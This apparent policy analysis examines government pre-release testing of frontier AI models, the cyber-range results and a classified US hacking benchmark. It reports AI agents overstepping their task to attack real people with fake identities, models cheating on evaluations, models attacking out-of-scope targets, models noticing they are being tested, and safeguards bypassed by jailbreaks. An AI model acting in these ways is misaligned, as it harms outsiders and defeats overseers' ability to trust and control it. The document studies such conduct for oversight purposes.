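In UK AISI's simulations, frontier models have completed long cyber-attacks on their own and have attacked outsiders without being told to. The US centre has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. Developers have fixed flaws in their safeguards after government testers reported them, but published cases of a developer delaying or withdrawing a model because of a government test result are hard to find.

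### How a government test runs

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its public release. Both agencies need an agreement with the developer first, because developers share unreleased models voluntarily, often in versions with weakened safeguards.

The testers then choose tasks. For cybersecurity, UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve hidden data. The institute has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests a particular skill, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps over several days. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from beginning to end.

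Testers run each task several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. They also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit can make a model look less capable than it is.

To interpret a score, testers compare it with earlier models' scores or estimate how long a human expert would need for the same task. They also have to check how the model got the score. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has since released software that helps evaluators follow what an agent did.

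The agency can then give the developer its findings and publish some of them. The developer may publish them too, usually in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The public sees only what the agency or the developer chooses to release.

### The US agreements of May 2026

By spring 2024, UK AISI had tested at least one frontier model before its release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had also tested publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. In April 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models together. They published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

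On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release and carry out other research. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs*). NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but didn't say which terms had changed. On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

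Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, Meta and Nvidia were not among the five that had government testing agreements in May. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord. A company can therefore promise the administration an external auditor without having agreed to let government testers see its models.

The centre reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were unreleased at the time. This is evidence that developers provide access, but not that they act on the findings. NIST gives no example of a developer improving a product as a result, and the centre has since stopped publishing results. For most of these evaluations, outsiders do not know what the testers found or what the developer did next.

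### Simulated attacks on a company network

UK AISI's best-known test is a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

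In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure later given as 3 of 10. By then, UK AISI had twice raised its estimate of the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

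Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close. If two models each have a 45% chance of succeeding on any attempt, their totals over ten attempts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of progress on its own. Stronger evidence comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on technology that runs industrial equipment. The version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April never completed it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts.

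The April failure on Cooling Tower also shows how little a failed test can prove. The model got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary IT systems, so UK AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The limit of 100 million tokens may also have held models back, since Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A model can also fail by chance. One that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts on average has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. A developer that skips a safeguard because a model failed a government test could be wrong within weeks.

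A successful attempt is also limited evidence of what a model could do on a real network, because the ranges have no active defenders, lack security tools that real networks often have, and do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

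Some sceptics doubt that such scores matter much in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the tests were wrong. Safeguards may have stopped attackers, criminals may need time to learn what a new model can do, and many break-ins never become public.

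A test may also measure something different from the threshold in a developer's if-then commitment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity under the company's framework if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model could finish The Last Ones in every attempt without meeting either condition, because the simulated network isn't hardened.

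OpenAI based its decision to classify Astra as Critical on benchmarks, tests by its own experts and tests by Irregular, a private security lab. In one of the internal tests, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Given this mixed evidence, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification. UK AISI is planning cyber ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during an attack. Those results would be more relevant to a threshold like OpenAI's.

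### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The US centre could test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without an agreement because the developer had published the model's weights. The centre, then called CAISI, ran the model on cloud hardware in April 2026. Its 1 May report estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The estimate rests on the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The centre analysed the results with a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has a capability *θ*ᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

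*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

The formula gives a model a 50% chance of solving a task when the model's capability equals the task's difficulty. The centre converted capability into points on a scale where every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

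DeepSeek's own published results made the model look about as good as American models that were two months old. Much of the difference from the centre's results comes from the choice of benchmarks. On a mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a software test that the centre wrote and has not released, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model may do well on a public benchmark partly because its training data included the questions, and a developer can choose which benchmarks to report. The centre chose its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

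These precautions matter because the centre belongs to a government that wants its own companies to lead. NIST says one purpose of the testing agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". UK AISI found a smaller gap, though it measured only cyber skills. In its tests, two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In the summer of 2026, the two agencies jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and concluded that it trailed the leading American closed models in cybersecurity.

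American developers could use this evidence to judge how long a restriction is likely to remain useful. If anyone can download a model as good at some dangerous task as a restricted one, the restricted model adds little to the tools attackers already have. In the earlier formula, *p*₀ has risen and the uplift has shrunk. A developer that restricts a new capability might expect to give defenders several months to prepare.

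An average over five subjects is a poor guide to any one danger, because the gap could be two months for one kind of attack and two years for another. The centre's comparison included science questions but did not test whether the models help people make biological or chemical weapons, so a developer can't use it to decide when to relax safeguards in those areas.

### The agents that attacked real people

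UK AISI obtained some of its most worrying evidence by accident. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Since 25 July, agents meant to solve a cyber challenge on a simulated network had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

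The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The rates these figures imply, 21% and 3%, are not a sound basis for comparison. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, UK AISI had also made a mistake in the task that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

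UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. He has a point, and UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. The finding is still useful because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. A developer that gives its own agents internet access during training or testing could learn from the incident not to rely on them to stay within the task.

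The incident doesn't show how often an agent would do this for an ordinary customer. UK AISI also can't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Its analysis found mixed evidence on this.

The institute decided to add finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, but its incident report doesn't mention any change that either company made to its models. OpenAI published its own disclosure, according to the website Noqta (2026).

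### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the task

UK AISI then built a simulation of this kind of failure, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It tested GPT-6 Astra in the simulation before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than six weeks after the July incident. The model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it couldn't reach any real system.

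Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published both figures in the system card on the day of release. It also reported that Astra did not sabotage any AI safety research in a separate UK AISI test.

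AISI published its own account on 28 September, having found such behaviour more often in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard cyber problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

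Both sets of results could be correct. A model may have learned to respect limits in one kind of situation but not in another, and OpenAI acknowledged that a rate of zero in its test did not establish that Astra would respect every limit. But the system card gave readers an incomplete picture, since OpenAI's summary of the UK AISI test had no figure for any earlier model. This is probably the clearest example so far of what a government test can add, because UK AISI tested a situation that OpenAI's test had not covered and got a different answer about whether Astra was safer than its predecessors.

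Astra often considered whether UK AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card, but cited earlier incidents as a reason not to dismiss the result. In those incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and had then taken harmful actions against real systems.

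Awareness of a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way. Government testers face the same problem, and it may get worse. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

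### What the developers did with the results

To judge whether a test result had any effect, readers need to know whether the developer had it before release, acknowledged it, and then changed the model, the safeguards or the release. The published information on these points is uneven.

| Test | Known before release? | Acknowledged? | Model or safeguards changed? | Release changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
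| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI doesn't say | UK AISI reports no response | UK AISI reports no change | Anthropic had already limited access |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | No, the weights were already public | The US centre reports no response | The US centre reports no change | DeepSeek could no longer recall the weights |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | No for Mythos 5, which was already out | Both companies worked with UK AISI; Noqta reports a disclosure by OpenAI | UK AISI reports no change | UK AISI reports no change |
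| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the system card | OpenAI links no change to the finding in its account of the test | OpenAI went ahead with the release |

Developers have responded more visibly when testers found a specific flaw. After joint work on safeguards in 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the US centre's report, and Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers got around them.

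A report of this kind is relatively easy to act on because it identifies a flaw the developer never intended, an engineer can repair it, and the testers can try the same attack again. UK AISI has continued to look for such weaknesses. In February 2026 it introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different harmful requests) even in the best-defended systems. By July it was also testing the monitors that companies use internally to watch their own models. This work provides evidence about *s*, the earlier formula's term for the share of attempts that safeguards stop.

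A result such as 3 successes in 10 attempts gives a developer much less guidance on how to respond. The company can't simply remove a model's ability to break into networks, because defenders use the same skill to test them. It can add safeguards or limit who uses the model, but its framework may require neither until the model crosses a threshold, and the government's test may not measure whether it has.

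The Mythos Preview case also shows how hard it is to credit a government test for a decision. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release when it announced it, before UK AISI had published anything. UK AISI may have shared results privately by then, or Anthropic may have relied entirely on its own tests. The published results supported the restriction after the fact. They were still useful because outsiders otherwise had only Anthropic's word that the model was unusually capable, and a company may have commercial reasons to claim this.

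OpenAI did add many safeguards to Astra. It encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use inside the company, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. It also extended its monitoring to customers, using a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it detects a serious problem. UK AISI's results would justify safeguards like these, but OpenAI attributes the internal controls to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to its own judgement that Astra might reach the Critical level. It describes the customer monitoring as an extension of the internal system. The government's evidence may have strengthened the case for these safeguards, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

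UK AISI's tests also suggested that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This could make this kind of monitoring less effective, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can complete the task without writing any. OpenAI discusses the finding alongside similar results of its own and says it has no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off. This comes close to a response to government evidence, although OpenAI doesn't present it as one.

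Developers could more easily act on the finding about explicit instructions. Clearer wording reduced the attacks in UK AISI's simulation from 12% of runs to 0.4% (2 in 500). A developer could add such wording to the standard instructions for its agents or advise customers to write it. OpenAI does not say in its account of the test whether it has done either. Clearer instructions are an inexpensive first step, but they would not replace monitoring, because the remaining attacks would still matter for a service that handles millions of tasks.

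Developers may well have made many more changes than they have announced. A company has little reason to publicize a problem it fixed before release, and an agency that depends on voluntary access has little to gain by embarrassing the company. Unannounced fixes may protect the public just as well, but they don't help other developers whose models could have the same fault, and they leave no way to check whether a developer kept a promise to consider government results. A developer could solve much of this problem by adding one line to its system card for each government finding, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. UK AISI did roughly that for its own procedures after the July incident.

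## Can developers follow a risk threshold that the government keeps secret?

A developer can follow a secret threshold if the government tells it which of its models have crossed it. But it can't plan a model around a threshold it hasn't seen, or show outsiders that it added safeguards at the right time. Developers have faced this problem since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order creates a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary process for developers to learn how the government classifies their models.

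### What section 3 sets up

The White House gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design both. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the work, while NIST, the US centre's parent body, has only a consulting role.

Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

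It isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes that phrase to mean the decision on coverage. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) reads the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments. Neither reading gives a developer a right to see its score, and section 5 rules out any right a company could enforce in court.

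Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidential information and intellectual property. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together. These partners are organisations that get the model early, for instance to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

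The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer could therefore have the government's findings while it can still change the model. However, the order sets no deadline for answering a developer's request, and it doesn't require the developer to do anything about the answer. Theo Bearman, one of the experts quoted by Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, wanted the framework to include clear expectations for how companies act on the findings before they release a model further. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation.)

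Section 3(c) expressly rules out using section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can therefore decline to hand over its model, though it can't stop the model from being classified as covered. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides which models are covered through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

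The threshold also covers only hacking, which is just part of what developers promise to test for, so it doesn't help a company decide whether its model has reached a threshold in biology. The access window applies to models that a company plans to release, but companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. O'Brien recommends that the NSA assess these internal models too. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test environment, is a good reason to follow his advice.

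### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline, but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

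The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House hasn't claimed otherwise. An official said the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It isn't asking for the classified benchmark or threshold.

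Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Companies submit these models under security terms that they agree on with the government. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

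Leaving out open-weight models is convenient for an administration that wants the world to adopt American ones. But a warning before release would be most valuable for these models, because their developers can't recall them.

It is uncertain how far developers have used the framework. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations were under way with frontier companies. He didn't say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A few days later, Protect Democracy alleged that new models were already passing through the review, but it made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it without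 direct knowledge. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why a government might hide the test

If attackers knew which exploits the benchmark included, they could work out what the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark, although she criticises the order as a whole. The tasks could also help attackers, because a realistic test of whether a model can break into a bank's network has to contain weaknesses like those in a real bank's network.

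Published tasks also stop being a reliable measure once developers can train on them. Unlike on most AI benchmarks, a high score here brings more scrutiny, so a developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to refuse or fail the published tasks while keeping the skills to do slightly different ones. A model could also score too high because its training data happened to include the answers, and its developer might then restrict it unnecessarily.

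There is also a strategic argument for secrecy. According to Semafor's *View*, the framework is mainly useful for getting an early look at new capabilities. These could be valuable for offensive and defensive cyber operations, and a government would want to keep them private anyway. The NSA may well see it this way. The argument is weaker for a developer, because an agency that wants to use a new hacking technique has a reason not to explain it to the company whose model found it.

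These arguments support keeping the tasks, and perhaps the exact pass mark, secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts, which kinds of capability count, or what a developer receives at the end. An attacker would gain little from learning, for example, that a developer gets its result in writing within two weeks.

### What developers and outsiders lose

Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, as Ropes & Gray warned when the order came out. Suppose a developer expects to release six models next year, and two of them will turn out to be covered. If it can predict which two, it needs to set aside at most 60 days for government access. If it can't, it has to set aside up to 180 days or risk a month's delay at the last minute. The developer could run its own tests during some of that time, so less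 time would be lost. Asking the government early whether a model is covered would help too, but a model that isn't covered halfway through development may be covered by the end, because further training can make it much better at hacking.

Companies that take part repeatedly can work out roughly where the threshold is. If the government says that a model scoring 40% on a developer's own hacking tests isn't covered, but that its successor scoring 60% is, the threshold probably lies between those scores. This works only if the developer's tests and the government's measure much the same thing and the agencies don't move the threshold. A new company has no such history. Semafor reports that some firms that weren't at the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the framework.

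Mistakes are also harder to find in a classified test. UK AISI disclosed the cheating and the faulty task in its evaluations, so other testers could learn from them. The NSA has a great deal of expertise and may catch similar faults, but a developer that receives only a verdict can't tell whether its model found a real exploit or a flaw in the test. Outsiders also can't tell whether the test misses something important. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators can't know whether the review checks for the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave the same gap.

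A developer that disagrees needs a way to object. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a written explanation, with secret details removed, and an appeal to a different authority. She also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop the release. The order's "up to 30 days" leaves details unsettled. She notes that during a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this summer, nobody had defined when the clock started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when time ran out.

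### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) focuses on the power the order gives to one official. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch errors. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements.

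The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies whose staff have security clearance would still make the final decision. The proposal takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

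NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations now have access to restricted models, and that nobody outside the process knows how the government chose them. A hospital or a small software project can't sensibly apply for trusted status without seeing the requirements. Developers also have a commercial interest in how partners are chosen, because early access can give one of their customers an advantage over another.

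An additional assessor takes time and resources. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities, but the 30-day limit makes that less certain. If an assessor needed ten days with each model and the agencies waited for its report, they would have 20 days left to reach a decision and warn the developer. Bearman notes that outside evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they get, and he favours longer access. The centres could save time by checking the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, then examining individual models only when a result was close or disputed.

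Their independence would also be limited. The centres don't need money from developers, but they do need funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably still catch technical mistakes, since spotting a flawed task doesn't depend on who funds the review. They might be less willing to tell their main customer that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. Their review would give a developer more reason to trust the verdict, but the developer would be no better able to predict it because the benchmark would remain classified.

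### What a developer could promise under three designs

A company can follow an if-then commitment only if it can tell when the condition is met. The table compares what a developer could write into its frontier safety framework if the government hid everything, hid only the tasks, or published both the tasks and the rule for deciding which models are covered. Y again stands for the promised safeguards.

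| What the government publishes | What the developer could promise | Who could check the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | To ask about every new model, and to apply Y if the government calls it covered | Only the developer and the government, unless one of them publishes the answer |
| The decision rule but not the tasks | To apply Y once its own tests suggest that a model is likely to meet the rule | Outsiders could compare the developer's published results with the rule |
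| The rule and the tasks | To apply Y if a model reaches a stated score on the government's test | Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test |

Even if the government keeps everything secret, a developer's promise to follow the threshold has some value. It commits the developer to ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold, which the order doesn't, and to act on the answer. But because the answer depends on the government's judgment, the developer can't say in advance what kind of model would trigger its safeguards. If the government raised the threshold for political reasons, the promise would become weaker even though the wording of the developer's policy stayed the same.

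If the government published its rule, a developer could estimate whether its model would be covered. For example, the government might announce that a model is covered if it takes over a secret simulated network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. The developer could then build a similarly difficult network and run the model on it many times. If the model succeeded in 10% of those attempts, it would have about a 7% chance of meeting the government's rule. That chance would be about 62% at a success rate of 30%, and about 95% at 50%. The developer could promise to apply its safeguards at 10%, well before the government was likely to call the model covered. These estimates would be wrong if the developer's network were much easier or harder than the secret one, but the agencies could reduce that problem by publishing old tasks after replacing them.

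De Mooy points to a precedent in export controls. For decades the US government has published limits on features such as encryption key length and computer hardware performance, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison is useful but inexact, because an engineer can read the key length from a product's design, whereas nobody knows how well a model can hack until somebody tests it.

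The closest equivalent to key length is the amount of computing used to train a model. A company knows this figure before training starts, and legislators have used it in earlier rules (10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in a Californian bill). However, later training that needs little computing can greatly improve a model's abilities without exceeding the limit. De Mooy therefore recommends such numbers only as a first screen, together with tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer could likewise promise in its policy to notify the government when a model passes the computing limit, and to add safeguards when the model is likely to meet the rule on hacking.

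If the government also published the tasks, developers could make the most precise commitments and outsiders could check them most easily. But it would also give developers and attackers the opportunities described earlier, and the score might soon stop measuring what it was meant to measure. For a hacking test, the best compromise seems to be publishing the rule and keeping the tasks secret. The developer can then plan, outsiders can see whether it kept its commitment, and the material most useful to an attacker stays classified.

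### Is the review voluntary for federal contractors?

The order doesn't make participation a condition of federal contracts. The unpublished framework may contain other terms, which only participating companies can check. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements with broad participation to tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, and says companies that stay out may face informal pressure. One of Axios' sources said the framework relies on firms that want to be in the government's "good graces". A company that hopes to sell to federal agencies has a reason to want that.

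The government also has powers that section 3(c) doesn't limit. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, although it didn't think the security concern justified the step. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply and relied on an export-control power that no administration had used on an AI model before. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

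The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how this kind of intervention affects companies' compliance with the voluntary order. A company might well join the review hoping to avoid a sudden directive, even if it thinks the test is poor. But the government hasn't said joining would protect it.

The Pentagon showed that it will use its leverage as a customer when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses of Claude. That dispute wasn't about testing, so it doesn't prove that an agency would punish a company for declining a test. A contractor could still reasonably worry that one would, particularly because the NSA both decides which models are covered and is a customer for them.

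The largest developers have some bargaining power. Under a national security directive from June, agencies are to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and avoid depending on a single supplier. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A smaller firm whose models the agencies could easily replace would find it harder to refuse the review, because refusing could put much of its business at risk even though the review is legally voluntary.

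## Is government evidence published quickly and clearly enough?

UK AISI publishes some of its test results within weeks, which is soon enough for many of a developer's decisions. Broader reports take months to prepare, and newer models may make their findings outdated soon after publication. Governments can issue a warning or a reassurance overnight, but a developer may not know from it what to do differently.

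### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

Suppose that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every *T* months. A measurement that is *L* months old then understates what the best current models can do by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

| Age of the measurement | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
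| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |

Both rates are plausible. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that governments requested at a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in a year, doubling every seven and a half months or faster. UK AISI has measured faster growth on cyber tasks.

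A result about one model doesn't age in this way. The model that UK AISI tested in April can do much the same things in December, although better tools may let people get more out of it. But the result becomes a worse guide to other models. A developer that wants to know whether its new model has crossed a threshold needs a test of that model, however recent the published reports are. Old evidence is more likely to mislead a developer about what attackers can do without its model (*p*₀ in the earlier formula). A developer that relies on a year-old figure may underestimate the tools attackers already have and so overestimate its model's uplift.

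The table describes capability, but risk can grow faster or slower than capability does. If an attack takes a skilled person 16 hours and a model must carry it out from beginning to end, progressing from two-hour to four-hour tasks still leaves the model of little use to the attacker. Two doublings later, it can do the whole job. By then, potential victims may have repaired the weakness, perhaps using the same model, or developers may have improved their safeguards.

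Evidence of actual harm also tends to arrive later than evidence of capability. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of criminals using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are. A developer can therefore combine last month's test result with a very old guess about the number of attackers, and the risk estimate will be no more reliable than that guess.

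### How old the published evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report* first came out in January 2025, and the second edition followed thirteen months later. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the full text then went for review to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This process makes the report unusually authoritative, but it also takes time. Two shorter updates in October and November 2025 cut the longest wait for new material to about nine months. By the time the second edition appeared, the figures in the first were at least thirteen months old. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a figure that old is too low by a factor of 3.6, and if it doubles every four months, by a factor of 9.5.

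UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, drawing on two years of its own tests. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so the newest were seven to eleven weeks old at publication, which is quick for a report of this breadth. Even a capability that doubles every four months would have grown by a factor of no more than about 1.6 in that time.

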